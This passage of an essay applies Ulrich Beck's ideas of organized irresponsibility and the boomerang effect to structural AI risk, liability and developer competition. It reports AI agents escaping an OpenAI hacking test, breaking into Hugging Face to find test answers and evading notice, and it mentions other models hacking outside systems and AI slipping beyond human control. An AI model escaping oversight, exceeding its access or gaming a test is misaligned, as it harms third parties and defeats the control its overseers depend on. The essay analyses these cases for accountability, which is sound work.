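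### "The system" as an excuse

When people cannot find a culprit, they often blame "the system". Beck thinks this lets a person go on doing something harmful while regarding it as the system's work, as if he or she were not really present: "One acts physically, without acting morally or politically." He compares this to treating the economy as a law of gravity.

Blaming "the system" is sometimes fair. A farmer who would go bankrupt without fertilizer has little choice, and giving it up would not make the groundwater any cleaner if the neighbours kept using it. The excuse is much less convincing from a trade association that lobbied for the farm policy in question. Whether it excuses anyone depends on what they could have done differently, what they would have lost by doing so, and what effect it would have had.

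Beck later extended the idea to finance. In his 2009 article he calls global market risk "a new form" of organized irresponsibility, because no trader or bank is strong enough to redirect the flow of money and no world government exists to restrain it. This stretches the concept. If nobody could have changed the outcome, the problem is a lack of control rather than of accountability, and the two call for different remedies. The 2008 financial crisis, at least, involved organized irresponsibility in the ordinary sense, which didn't require an uncontrollable market. Particular banks had sold bad mortgages. They later paid American authorities many billions of dollars in settlements with their shareholders' money, and hardly any senior bankers went to prison.

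### Relations of definition

All these mechanisms depend on rules about who has to prove what. Beck calls these rules relations of definition, after Marx's "relations of production", but his concern is who has the power to decide what counts as a risk rather than who owns the factories. Giddens lists what such rules have to specify: who determines how harmful a product is and what level of risk is acceptable, what counts as sufficient proof when experts disagree, and who decides on compensation.

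The rules matter because knowing the causes of an accident does not settle who is to blame. In the introduction to *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, Beck recalls the industrial accidents of the nineteenth century. When a worker loses an arm in a machine, the cause could be the worker, who put the arm in the wrong place, the engineer, who designed the machine, or the employer, who sped up the work. Research cannot single out one of them as "the" cause, because the accident would not have happened without all three. Societies settled the question of blame through conflict and agreement. Germany's accident insurance law of 1884, for example, made employers pay into a common fund that compensated injured workers regardless of fault, and in return workers largely lost the right to sue.

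Different rules would have equally large effects on the ten plants:

| What the rule requires | 180 cases, 80 due to pollution | 250 cases, 150 due to pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Patients must show that one particular plant probably made them ill | Nobody receives anything | Nobody receives anything |
| Patients must show that the plants together probably made them ill | Nobody receives anything | All 250 receive full damages |
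| Patients receive damages in proportion to the chance that pollution made them ill | Each receives 44 per cent, equal to 80 full awards | Each receives 60 per cent, equal to 150 full awards |

In the worse year, what the plants owe depends only on the rule. Under the first rule, they owe nothing. Under the second, they owe 250 full awards, including 100 for people they did not harm. Under the third, they owe the equivalent of 150 full awards, which is the right total, but every injured patient receives too little and every other patient too much. Lawmakers can also change who carries the burden of proof, and Japanese judges did something similar when they accepted statistical evidence in pollution cases.

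Beck thought that these rules would become the main object of conflict. In the first stage of an environmental dispute, campaigners have to convince people that a danger exists. He believed that the West German movement had won that argument surprisingly quickly, by the mid-1980s, and then stalled. Everyone now agreed that rivers and forests were in trouble, but the arguments that had proved this did not show who should pay. "Legalized normal poisoning" continued because limits were generous and victims could not meet the demands for proof. He argued that more scientific horror stories would not help, but that a small change in liability law might.

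### Many hands, responsibility gaps and conspiracy

Several other ideas resemble organized irresponsibility, and writers often conflate them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and added three more barriers to accountability. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability.

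Many hands can lead to organized irresponsibility, but they don't always. The law makes an airline compensate passengers after a crash, however many mechanics worked on the plane. Organized irresponsibility can also occur without many hands, as at Altenstadt, where everybody knew which factory the dust came from. Nissenbaum's point about software companies comes closest to Beck, because the obstacle to accountability there is a contract rather than confusion over who did what.

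The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He considers machines that learn from experience, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. In his view, it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control, and there is nobody else to blame. Beck's cases differ because several people may deserve blame and escape it.

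Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe a mental process. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the fit ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were also listening. This helps to explain why people fail to act, but organized irresponsibility doesn't depend on how anyone feels. For example, a plant manager may feel very guilty and still never face a claim.

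Organized irresponsibility can arise without a conspiracy. The farmers, companies and officials in Beck's circle have not agreed on anything, and each may be following the rules. But people can also exploit such rules deliberately. In 2006 an American federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, partly by insisting that the evidence was still in doubt. A strict standard of proof gave them a reason to pay for research and publicity that created doubt. Beck had noticed this incentive, writing that the advantage in ecological conflicts goes to those who deny a hazard or, when denial fails, obscure who caused it. *Between Marx and Foucault* (2018), a conference paper, treats organized irresponsibility as a systematic power relation. That seems right, provided that "power" includes advantages nobody planned.

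### Does somebody always get the blame?

The anthropologist Mary Douglas thought people almost always find someone to blame for a misfortune. In *Risk and Blame* (1992), she argued that every society has habits of blaming, and that these help hold it together. Some communities blame the victim for breaking a taboo, while others blame a rival or an outside enemy. She thought modern Western societies came close to treating every death as somebody's fault and every accident as negligence. If she is right, Beck's risk society should have too much blame rather than too little.

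Giddens partly agrees. He writes that where people no longer share an understanding of who is responsible for what, culpability can "appear everywhere", which leads to a society full of lawsuits. In his example, a visitor slips on a garden path and sues the owner. Compensation then has little to do with who caused the harm.

Douglas's argument does not undermine most of Beck's, because people can blame someone without holding them accountable. Newspapers can denounce a chemical company for years while it wins every case in court. Douglas's theory better explains whom people accuse, while Beck's better explains why the accusation so often has no consequences.

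Asbestos and tobacco are harder for Beck to explain, because in those cases the accusations led to payments. In 1973 an American appeals court upheld a verdict against several makers of asbestos products for Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation for 33 years, although nobody could say whose dust had made him ill. In *Liability for Asbestos Related Disease in England and Germany*, Best writes that damages in the United States were then high, that healthy people who had been exposed made claims as well as the sick, and that many companies and insurers got into serious difficulty. In the tobacco settlement of 1998, the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 American states about 206 billion dollars over 25 years.

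These cases look less like exceptions under the arithmetic of the ten plants. Mesothelioma, one of Borel's illnesses, is a cancer that rarely occurs without asbestos, so lawyers hardly needed to argue about other causes. Smokers are about twenty times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, which puts the chance that smoking caused a smoker's lung cancer at about 95 per cent. Both probabilities are far above the threshold that protects the ten plants. Individual smokers still lost nearly every suit for forty years, partly because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. The states succeeded by suing over the medical costs of whole populations, which let them rely on statistics instead of proving why any one patient fell ill.

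So Beck was wrong if he meant that modern institutions cannot assign liability for manufactured risks. The mechanisms he described block liability most effectively when a product raises the rate of a common disease by less than double, when many firms contribute, and when the illness takes decades to appear. Much air pollution meets all three conditions. Asbestos meets only the last two, and judges found a way to assign liability even though many firms had contributed.

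Some of the compensation also came from people who had not made the decisions. Giddens lists asbestos among the causes of the losses at Lloyd's. The investors who lost money there had backed old insurance policies and had never run an asbestos factory, while many of the executives responsible were retired or dead. The cigarette companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack within days of the 1998 settlement, so smokers paid much of the bill. Beck says in his 2009 article that the individual is the final recipient of the risks that institutions cannot manage, and in these cases individuals paid for the compensation as well.

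In reply to Giddens, Galantino argues that responsibility loses its connection with the people who made the decisions both when nobody is to blame and when anybody might be. A search for culprits may then find only scapegoats. She discusses the 2007 fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, which killed seven workers. The trial exposed serious failings by individuals, but in her view the focus on them left unexamined both everyone else's share of the responsibility and the belief that companies can fully control such dangers.

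Her other case is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. A court convicted seven members of an official risk commission of manslaughter for assessing the danger poorly. Italy's supreme court cleared six of them in 2015, and the seventh, a civil protection official, received a two-year sentence. Galantino writes that local administrators never had to answer for failing to check and strengthen the buildings. Courts did convict engineers over the collapse of a student residence, so accountability extended somewhat further than her account suggests. But the trial that drew the most attention was about what experts had said about the earthquake, rather than why so many buildings collapsed.

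This reply risks making the theory impossible to refute, because it counts both an absence and an abundance of culprits as confirmation. The concept needs a test it could fail, and a reasonable one is whether the people who decide to create a risk can expect to bear costs roughly in line with the harm. American asbestos litigation partly met this test. It bankrupted the largest producer, Johns-Manville, in 1982 and, together with regulation, helped end most uses of the material. The tobacco settlement did worse, because the companies could pass the cost on to their customers and stay in business.

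## Harm without a culpable actor in structural AI risk

Structural AI risk raises the possibility that AI could do great harm without anyone deserving blame for it. By contrast, asbestos and cigarette companies sold products that killed people, and the long legal fights were about whether anyone would make them pay. The idea of structural AI risk comes from a 2019 article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They don't mention Beck or Giddens, but they want historians and social scientists to join the debate on AI because they study how wars, segregation and climate change can come about even though nobody necessarily wanted them.

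### Influence in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before a harm, when a machine fails or a person abuses it. Governments then respond with measures aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the causes often arise earlier. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

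They use "structure" to mean the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. AI can change these, as in their example of AI that reveals where a country's missile submarines are. It could also change incentives in cyber warfare. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, a government that only wants to protect itself has a reason to break into a rival's networks first. AI might also favour big companies so strongly that markets turn into monopolies, or make personal data so profitable that privacy erodes. All of this could happen without a malfunction or a malicious user.

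Competition in turn affects how carefully people build and use AI. Military planners may know that an autonomous weapon can malfunction and still feel they need it, since an enemy who has one will react faster. Better engineering would make the weapon safer but would not remove the pressure to have it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect a country's legislatures, regulators and courts to change such incentives for everybody at once. No comparable authority exists between countries, so governments have to agree among themselves, as they did over CFCs.

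### The Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

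The crash is a good example of structure affecting AI, but it fails Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. They write that in many situations the level of risk "would basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. If the engineers had left the brake on, Herzberg would probably have lived. The pressure on them explains their decision but doesn't make it irrelevant. The test can have a different result for the general risk than for a particular harm. Several companies were hurrying to put self-driving cars on the road, so one careful company would have done much less to change the risk that one of these cars would eventually kill somebody.

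The legal aftermath looks more like one of Beck's cases. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A year later, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had a television show playing on her phone before the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had criticized the driver, Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight, but only she was criminally charged.

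### Five developers

To illustrate what the one-agent test measures, suppose five developers are each building an AI system that has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all five systems are safe is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 96.9 per cent.

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
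|---|---|
| All five run a 50 per cent risk | 96.9 per cent |
| One cuts its risk to 5 per cent | 94.1 per cent |
| One withdraws | 93.8 per cent |
| All five cut their risk to 5 per cent | 22.6 per cent |
| Four run a 5 per cent risk and one runs 50 per cent | 59.3 per cent |

A developer that withdraws lowers the total by only 3.1 percentage points, and by less if its engineers and customers move to the other four. If all five become careful together, the total falls by 74 points. Zwetsloot and Dafoe have this pattern in mind, and it supports their view that such risks need rules for everyone.

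But it is a poor excuse for any one developer. If the disaster would kill a million people, withdrawing would save about 31,000 lives on average. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), counted ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic, and 3.1 per cent is not even very small.

When every developer is reckless, one developer's conduct hardly affects the total risk. But if the others are careful, as in the last row of the table, a single developer that goes back to a 50 per cent risk raises the total from 22.6 to 59.3 per cent and is clearly at fault. Whether a risk is structural therefore depends on what the other actors are doing, and a successful agreement would turn a structural risk into one with an obvious potential culprit.

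Above all, the test doesn't measure blame. Each of the five developers knowingly runs an even chance of disaster, and being one of five doesn't make any of them innocent. To show that no actor is culpable, one must also show that each behaved reasonably in its situation. A developer might argue, for instance, that a more careless company would take its place. If the replacement ran a 90 per cent risk, withdrawing would raise the total risk to 99.4 per cent, so staying would be the better choice. The argument is valid if the prediction is right, but each company has an interest in believing the prediction, and all five may believe it.

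### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by accountability. They ask whether a unified group created the technology, what the group expected, and whether it meant to do harm. The answers lead to six types:

1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single company, army or other group is primarily accountable for the technology.
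2. **Bigger than expected:** the creators did not expect it to have much effect on society.
3. **Worse than expected:** they expected a large effect but no substantial risk.
4. **Wilful indifference:** they expected harm and accepted it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
5. **Criminal weaponization:** criminals built it to do harm.
6. **State weaponization:** a government built it to do harm.

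Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the first type. Psychologists use the same term, but here it concerns how many organizations made the technology, not what anyone felt. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes.

In 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao over the crash in that example. He had traded from his parents' house and placed huge orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in an American court the following year. Yet regulators had earlier emphasized a very large automated sale by another trader, and economists have doubted that Sarao could have caused the crash alone. Convicting him therefore did not address most of what had made the market fragile.

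Critch and Russell also tell a story in which employers use an algorithm to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, so they watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them, which seems to confirm the predictions. Each employer only declines to hire someone who looks risky. A second story, in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until people can no longer stop them, is an early version of gradual disempowerment.

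The tree has a weakness, because it sorts cases by the number of creators before it sorts them by the creators' intentions. One company that pollutes for profit belongs under wilful indifference, but if ten unconnected companies do the same, their pollution can end up under diffusion of responsibility, even though they are just as indifferent. Beck's cases usually involve several polluters, and most would fit both types.

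Other researchers have noticed the difficulty of assigning responsibility. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and listed "complex attribution and responsibility" among 50 sources of systemic risk. It recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible.

### Does "structural" excuse negligence?

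Researchers on an online forum about AI safety have argued over whether the word "structural" absolves people of blame. The dispute started when Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word "accident" absolves developers who should have known better. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) He found "misuse" no better, since it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He thought most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change.

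Several readers disagreed with Krueger about whether the word "accident" removes blame. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop. Rohin Shah thought the word "structural" removed blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like one in which no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that talking about accidents would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that make developers less careful.

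Shah is probably right about how the word sounds, and Krueger is probably right about the incentives. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, offers a way to hold both views by treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than as a separate category of risks. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, and the Uber crash can have both bad incentives and bad decisions among its causes.

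One commenter on the post listed the degrees of fault that lawyers distinguish:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knew the harm would follow as a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew it might follow.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

Producers who call a harm a latent side effect are claiming the lowest degree of fault. AI developers announced many of the dangers themselves, so recklessness would often be a fairer description of their conduct. Competition may make that conduct more understandable, but they still knew about those dangers.

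### Author, accountable agent and liable party

The main difference between Beck's theory and structural risk becomes clear if we apply the three senses of "responsible" that Giddens distinguishes:

| Sense of "responsible" | Organized irresponsibility | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the event | Known, at least roughly | Many contributors, and no single one makes much difference |
| Accountable agent | Often behaved badly, but nobody calls them to account | May have behaved reasonably |
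| Liable party | Nobody, because the rules protect the authors | Nobody, and perhaps rightly |
| Remedy | Change the rules of proof and liability | Change the incentives for everyone at once |

In a purely structural case, unlike in Beck's cases, even a perfect court with all the evidence might find nobody to blame. Giddens writes that responsibility requires a decision with "discernable consequences". A ministry makes such a decision when it licenses a pesticide, but when one employer in Critch and Russell's story turns down one applicant, that decision has barely any discernable consequences for the cycle of unemployment and arrests.

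Giddens had already warned against confusing people who are not culpable with people who escape blame under organized irresponsibility. In his view, people escape blame because everyone treats a manufactured risk as an external one. For example, a company may speak of pollution as though it were bad weather, or an AI executive may describe the technology's arrival as inevitable. The avalanche is an unfortunate image because nobody made the mountain steep, whereas investors, executives and governments made the AI market competitive.

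The theories are closer in practice than they appear in the table. Beck's farmers, who overproduced because farm policy left them little choice, were already in a structural trap. A liability law that applies to every company also changes every company's incentives, so it is a remedy under either theory. The theories diverge where no shared law binds the parties. One can at least imagine a court that would convict Beck's polluter, but a government that builds an autonomous weapon because its enemy has one may be facing a problem that no court could solve.

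### Young on responsibility without blame

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) argued that people can be responsible for addressing a structural harm even when nobody is to blame for it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother of two whose landlord sells the building to a developer. Sandy looks for a flat within reach of her job, but the flats she can afford are far away, so she spends much of her money on a car and then cannot pay the three months' rent she needs as a deposit. She and her children face homelessness, even though no landlord has cheated her, the agents are polite, and everyone has obeyed the law.

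Young calls this structural injustice. She thinks blame is the wrong response because it singles out a culprit from everyone else for a past wrongful act. In her view, everyone who takes part in the process that produces the injustice shares a responsibility to change it, which they can only do together. How much each person should do depends on their power, how far they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organize. Young still holds people who commit wrongs liable in the ordinary way.

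Her account suits the five developers better than blame does in one respect, because it treats the small effect of any one developer's withdrawal as a reason for collective action. A developer that cannot safely slow down alone can still support a rule that would slow down all five, and it has far more influence over such a rule than most people do. If it lobbies against the rule, it can no longer use competitive pressure as an excuse.

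The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, doubted that one can keep blame out for long. If people have a duty to work for change and do nothing for a year, they have failed in that duty, and it seems odd not to blame them. This objection is hard to answer, and it strengthens the case against structural excuses, because a harm that began without a culpable actor may acquire several if the people who could change the rules fail to do so over the years.

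### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts who should deal with the risks of AI. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each was to the risk and how responsible it was for addressing it.

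Developers of general-purpose AI had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public whom AI affects mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. This resembles Luhmann's division between those who decide and those who live with the result. The experts rated companies that supply data and computing power as the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

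Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same gap between the people at risk and the people in charge. There, standards, inspectors and liability law give the people in charge a reason to be careful, but comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many share responsibility and no one ends up holding it. A cautious developer falls behind its competitors, which tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups that the experts consider most responsible, could then fail together.

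On average, the expert panel estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over 100 billion dollars. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, so the drop is more informative than the percentages. It is what one would expect if competition is dangerous mainly because nobody has yet restrained all the competitors.

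The study is limited by its definition of responsibility, which combines who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm. A developer could score 5 because it causes a problem or because it alone can fix it. The experts also judged who should prevent harm, which is closer to Young's question than to a court's. Even so, they didn't regard responsibility as hopelessly scattered, since they named two groups for nearly every risk. The accountability sink is a fear about what those groups will do, which is Beck's problem rather than harm without a culpable actor.

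### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test of hacking skills at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

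California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the state can prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, the company's conduct was closer to recklessness than to accident.

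In this break-in, the named defendant counts against the thesis of harm without a culpable actor. Better isolation or closer monitoring at one company would probably have prevented the break-in, so it fails the one-agent test even more clearly than the Uber crash. OpenAI also lacks the protection that Beck's polluters get from the problem of proof, because it admits that the agents were its own.

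OpenAI's reply is partly structural. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesperson's complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint has some merit, because greater care by OpenAI would not have removed the general risk. A news summary, *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), mentions four cases in which Anthropic's model Claude hacked into outside systems, and says that Google has confirmed similar behaviour by its model Gemini.

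American courts have long refused to accept "everyone does it" as a complete defence. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. In the *T. J. Hooper* decision of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. If every AI laboratory is running the same unreasonable risk, the natural conclusion is that each of them is culpable.

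The case also exposed gaps of the kind Beck described. According to the same summary, AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report only "critical safety incidents", which involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, a billion dollars of damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the break-in. As with Beck's acceptable levels, harm below the limit gets little official recognition. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face decided not to sue, although its head, Clément Delangue, wants a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

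California therefore relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total depends on what counts as a violation, which clearly illustrates Beck's point about relations of definition. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 public. Counting 80 incidents once against each entity would give 400,000 dollars, which is trivial for a company of this size. Counting a million misled customers would give at least 2.5 billion dollars.

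The agents' autonomy is a separate difficulty. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and on Matthias's account of the responsibility gap, it might be unfair to blame anyone for an act they could not predict. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. California's argument requires only that this sort of attack was likely, not that anyone predicted the particular one. That seems right, since the owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without having known who the victim would be.

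The law could also avoid the question of blame. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes to apply the American rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, under which a company pays for the damage however careful it was. OpenAI would then be liable even if it had done nothing wrong. Somebody can therefore be made to pay for harm even when nobody is culpable, as under Germany's accident insurance law of 1884. But the rule works only if there is somebody to charge, and Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, warns that corporate liability doesn't cover AI agents with no owner. Somebody must have released such an agent, but its victims might never find out who.

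A second lawsuit comes closer to the remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. An order binding all five companies could reduce the risk far more than a penalty for one, as in the table of five developers. The groups still have to show that each company broke the law, and a court in San Francisco has little power over developers in China.

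## The boomerang effect and whether AI risk spares its producers

A developer that no court can hold liable may still have a selfish reason to be careful, because the harm it causes could also affect it. In *Risk Society*, Beck calls this the boomerang effect and claims that risks "sooner or later" catch up with those who produce or profit from them. If he is right, organized irresponsibility has a natural limit, because even polluters who are never held responsible are harmed by the damage they cause.

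### How harm comes back

Beck concedes that risk often follows class, writing that "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". Cheap housing tends to stand near factories, and people with enough money can move away or buy cleaner food. But he argues that these private ways of avoiding risk become less effective as pollution spreads, which he sums up as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." A well-informed shopper can avoid liver from old cattle, which may contain a lot of lead, but rich and poor households share the same water supply and air.

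Sending the danger abroad does not get rid of it. Hazardous chemical production moved to poor countries, where some farm workers spread pesticides with their bare hands. Beck points out that the pesticides then came back to rich countries in fruit, cocoa beans and tea.

His main example is again West German farming. Fertilizer use grew much faster than harvests, and between 1951 and 1983 potato yields rose by just 20 per cent. Use of agricultural chemicals also grew, from 25,000 tonnes in 1975 to 35,000 in 1983. Meanwhile, farmers were making the soil they depended on less fertile, and 519 of 680 grassland plant species were in danger. (The English edition places these plants in Greenland, probably because the translator misread *Grünland*, the German for grassland.)

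The damage can also reach producers through their property. Dying forests and land beside planned power stations sell for less. Beck calls this "ecological expropriation", because the owners keep their legal title while the property becomes worthless. During a smog alert, even the polluting factories have to stop work. Beck expected such losses to change people's politics. Spa towns had opposed air-quality standards, but he thought they would soon support the standards if the law made them advertise their smog levels.

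Harm can change policy quickly when it reaches the people in charge. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849, and Parliament went on arguing about sewers for years. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of the Thames made parts of the Houses of Parliament almost unusable. Members then took 18 days to pass a law funding new sewers.

Those members could order the whole remedy themselves, but most of Beck's producers cannot. A farmer who ploughs carelessly loses his own topsoil, so he has a good reason to plough better. But if he cuts back on fertilizer, he still drinks almost the same groundwater, because his neighbours have not cut back. Beck writes that perpetrator and victim eventually "become identical", which may be true of farmers as a group, but it gives each farmer much less reason to change than Beck suggests.

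### Nuclear war as the limit case

Beck's extreme example is nuclear war, which would destroy the aggressor too. He sees that it is an awkward case for his theory, because producers normally learn from a boomerang when it hits them, but a nuclear war would leave nobody to learn from it.

People can also act on a harm that they only expect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew back, and the following year their governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both leaders had some evidence of the harm, including Hiroshima and an American test in 1954 whose fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Each also knew that his own order might be enough to start the war, so he could not tell himself that his decision would make little difference.

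### Can the rich buy their way out?

Many sociologists think Beck exaggerated how often harm comes back to the people who produce it. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, writes that the boomerang "rarely returns to the pitcher". His example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans that year. Residents with cars could leave, while many of the poorest, most of them African American, had no way out. Mythen also cites Alan Scott's reply to Beck that smog is as hierarchical as poverty as long as some places have less of it.

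Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, argues that class matters more as risks grow. ("Bads", such as pollution, are the opposite of goods.) Suppose pollution takes a year off people's lives in a city's dirty districts and nothing in its clean ones. A house in a clean district then comes with an extra year of life. If the pollution gets five times worse, the house comes with five extra years, and richer families will outbid poorer ones for it. Curran thinks Beck missed this because he pictured risk as a catastrophe that hits everyone, and so paid too little attention to degrees of harm. Curran's doctoral thesis, *The Social Production and Distribution of Risk* (2013), extends the argument to financial risk.

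Beck replied the same year in the *British Journal of Sociology*, and made much the same case in a working paper. In his view, Curran looks only at the risks individuals face and overlooks those that threaten whole systems. Beck (2013), in *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, denies that he ever expected people to become more equal, and calls class "too soft a category" for the inequality that global risks produce. After the financial crisis of 2008, for instance, governments took over the risks of big banks and passed the cost to pensioners through austerity. Beck thinks the language of class, which sociologists developed for conflicts inside one country, cannot describe such transfers, especially when they cross borders.

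This is a fair criticism of some research on class, but making it means conceding most of what Mythen and Curran wanted. If banks can pass their losses to pensioners, the harm falls on people who did not produce the risk. Beck had already moved in this direction in his 2009 article, where he writes that those who benefit from risks are not those who bear the consequences. By then he thought the main question was who has the power to divert a danger onto others. Curran (2018), in *Beck’s creative challenge to class analysis*, notes that Beck's influence on the study of class did not come mainly from scholars accepting his original claims.

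The 2009 article also best reconciles the two sides. Beck describes climate change as both hierarchical and democratic, because the greater the threat to the planet, the less chance even the richest have of avoiding it. In the example of the polluted city, people with money can buy more and more safety until there are no clean districts left to move to and money no longer protects them.

### A catastrophe that spares no one

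An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI developers too, and some of them take the possibility seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had announced he was leaving over the race with OpenAI. Hubinger agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was "trying its best".

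A small calculation helps to explain why people go on building something that they think could kill them. Suppose a developer gains 5 by proceeding and loses 100 in a catastrophe, so that each percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 1. Suppose also that each system has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, as with the five developers described earlier.

If the developer is alone, stopping lowers the risk by 50 points and gives up a gain of only 5, so it stops. If it is one of five and the other four proceed, stopping lowers the risk from 96.9 to 93.8 per cent. That reduction is worth about 3, less than the gain of 5, so it proceeds. All five can reason this way, and the boomerang effect then deters none of them, even though each faces almost certain harm and an average loss of 97 for a gain of 5.

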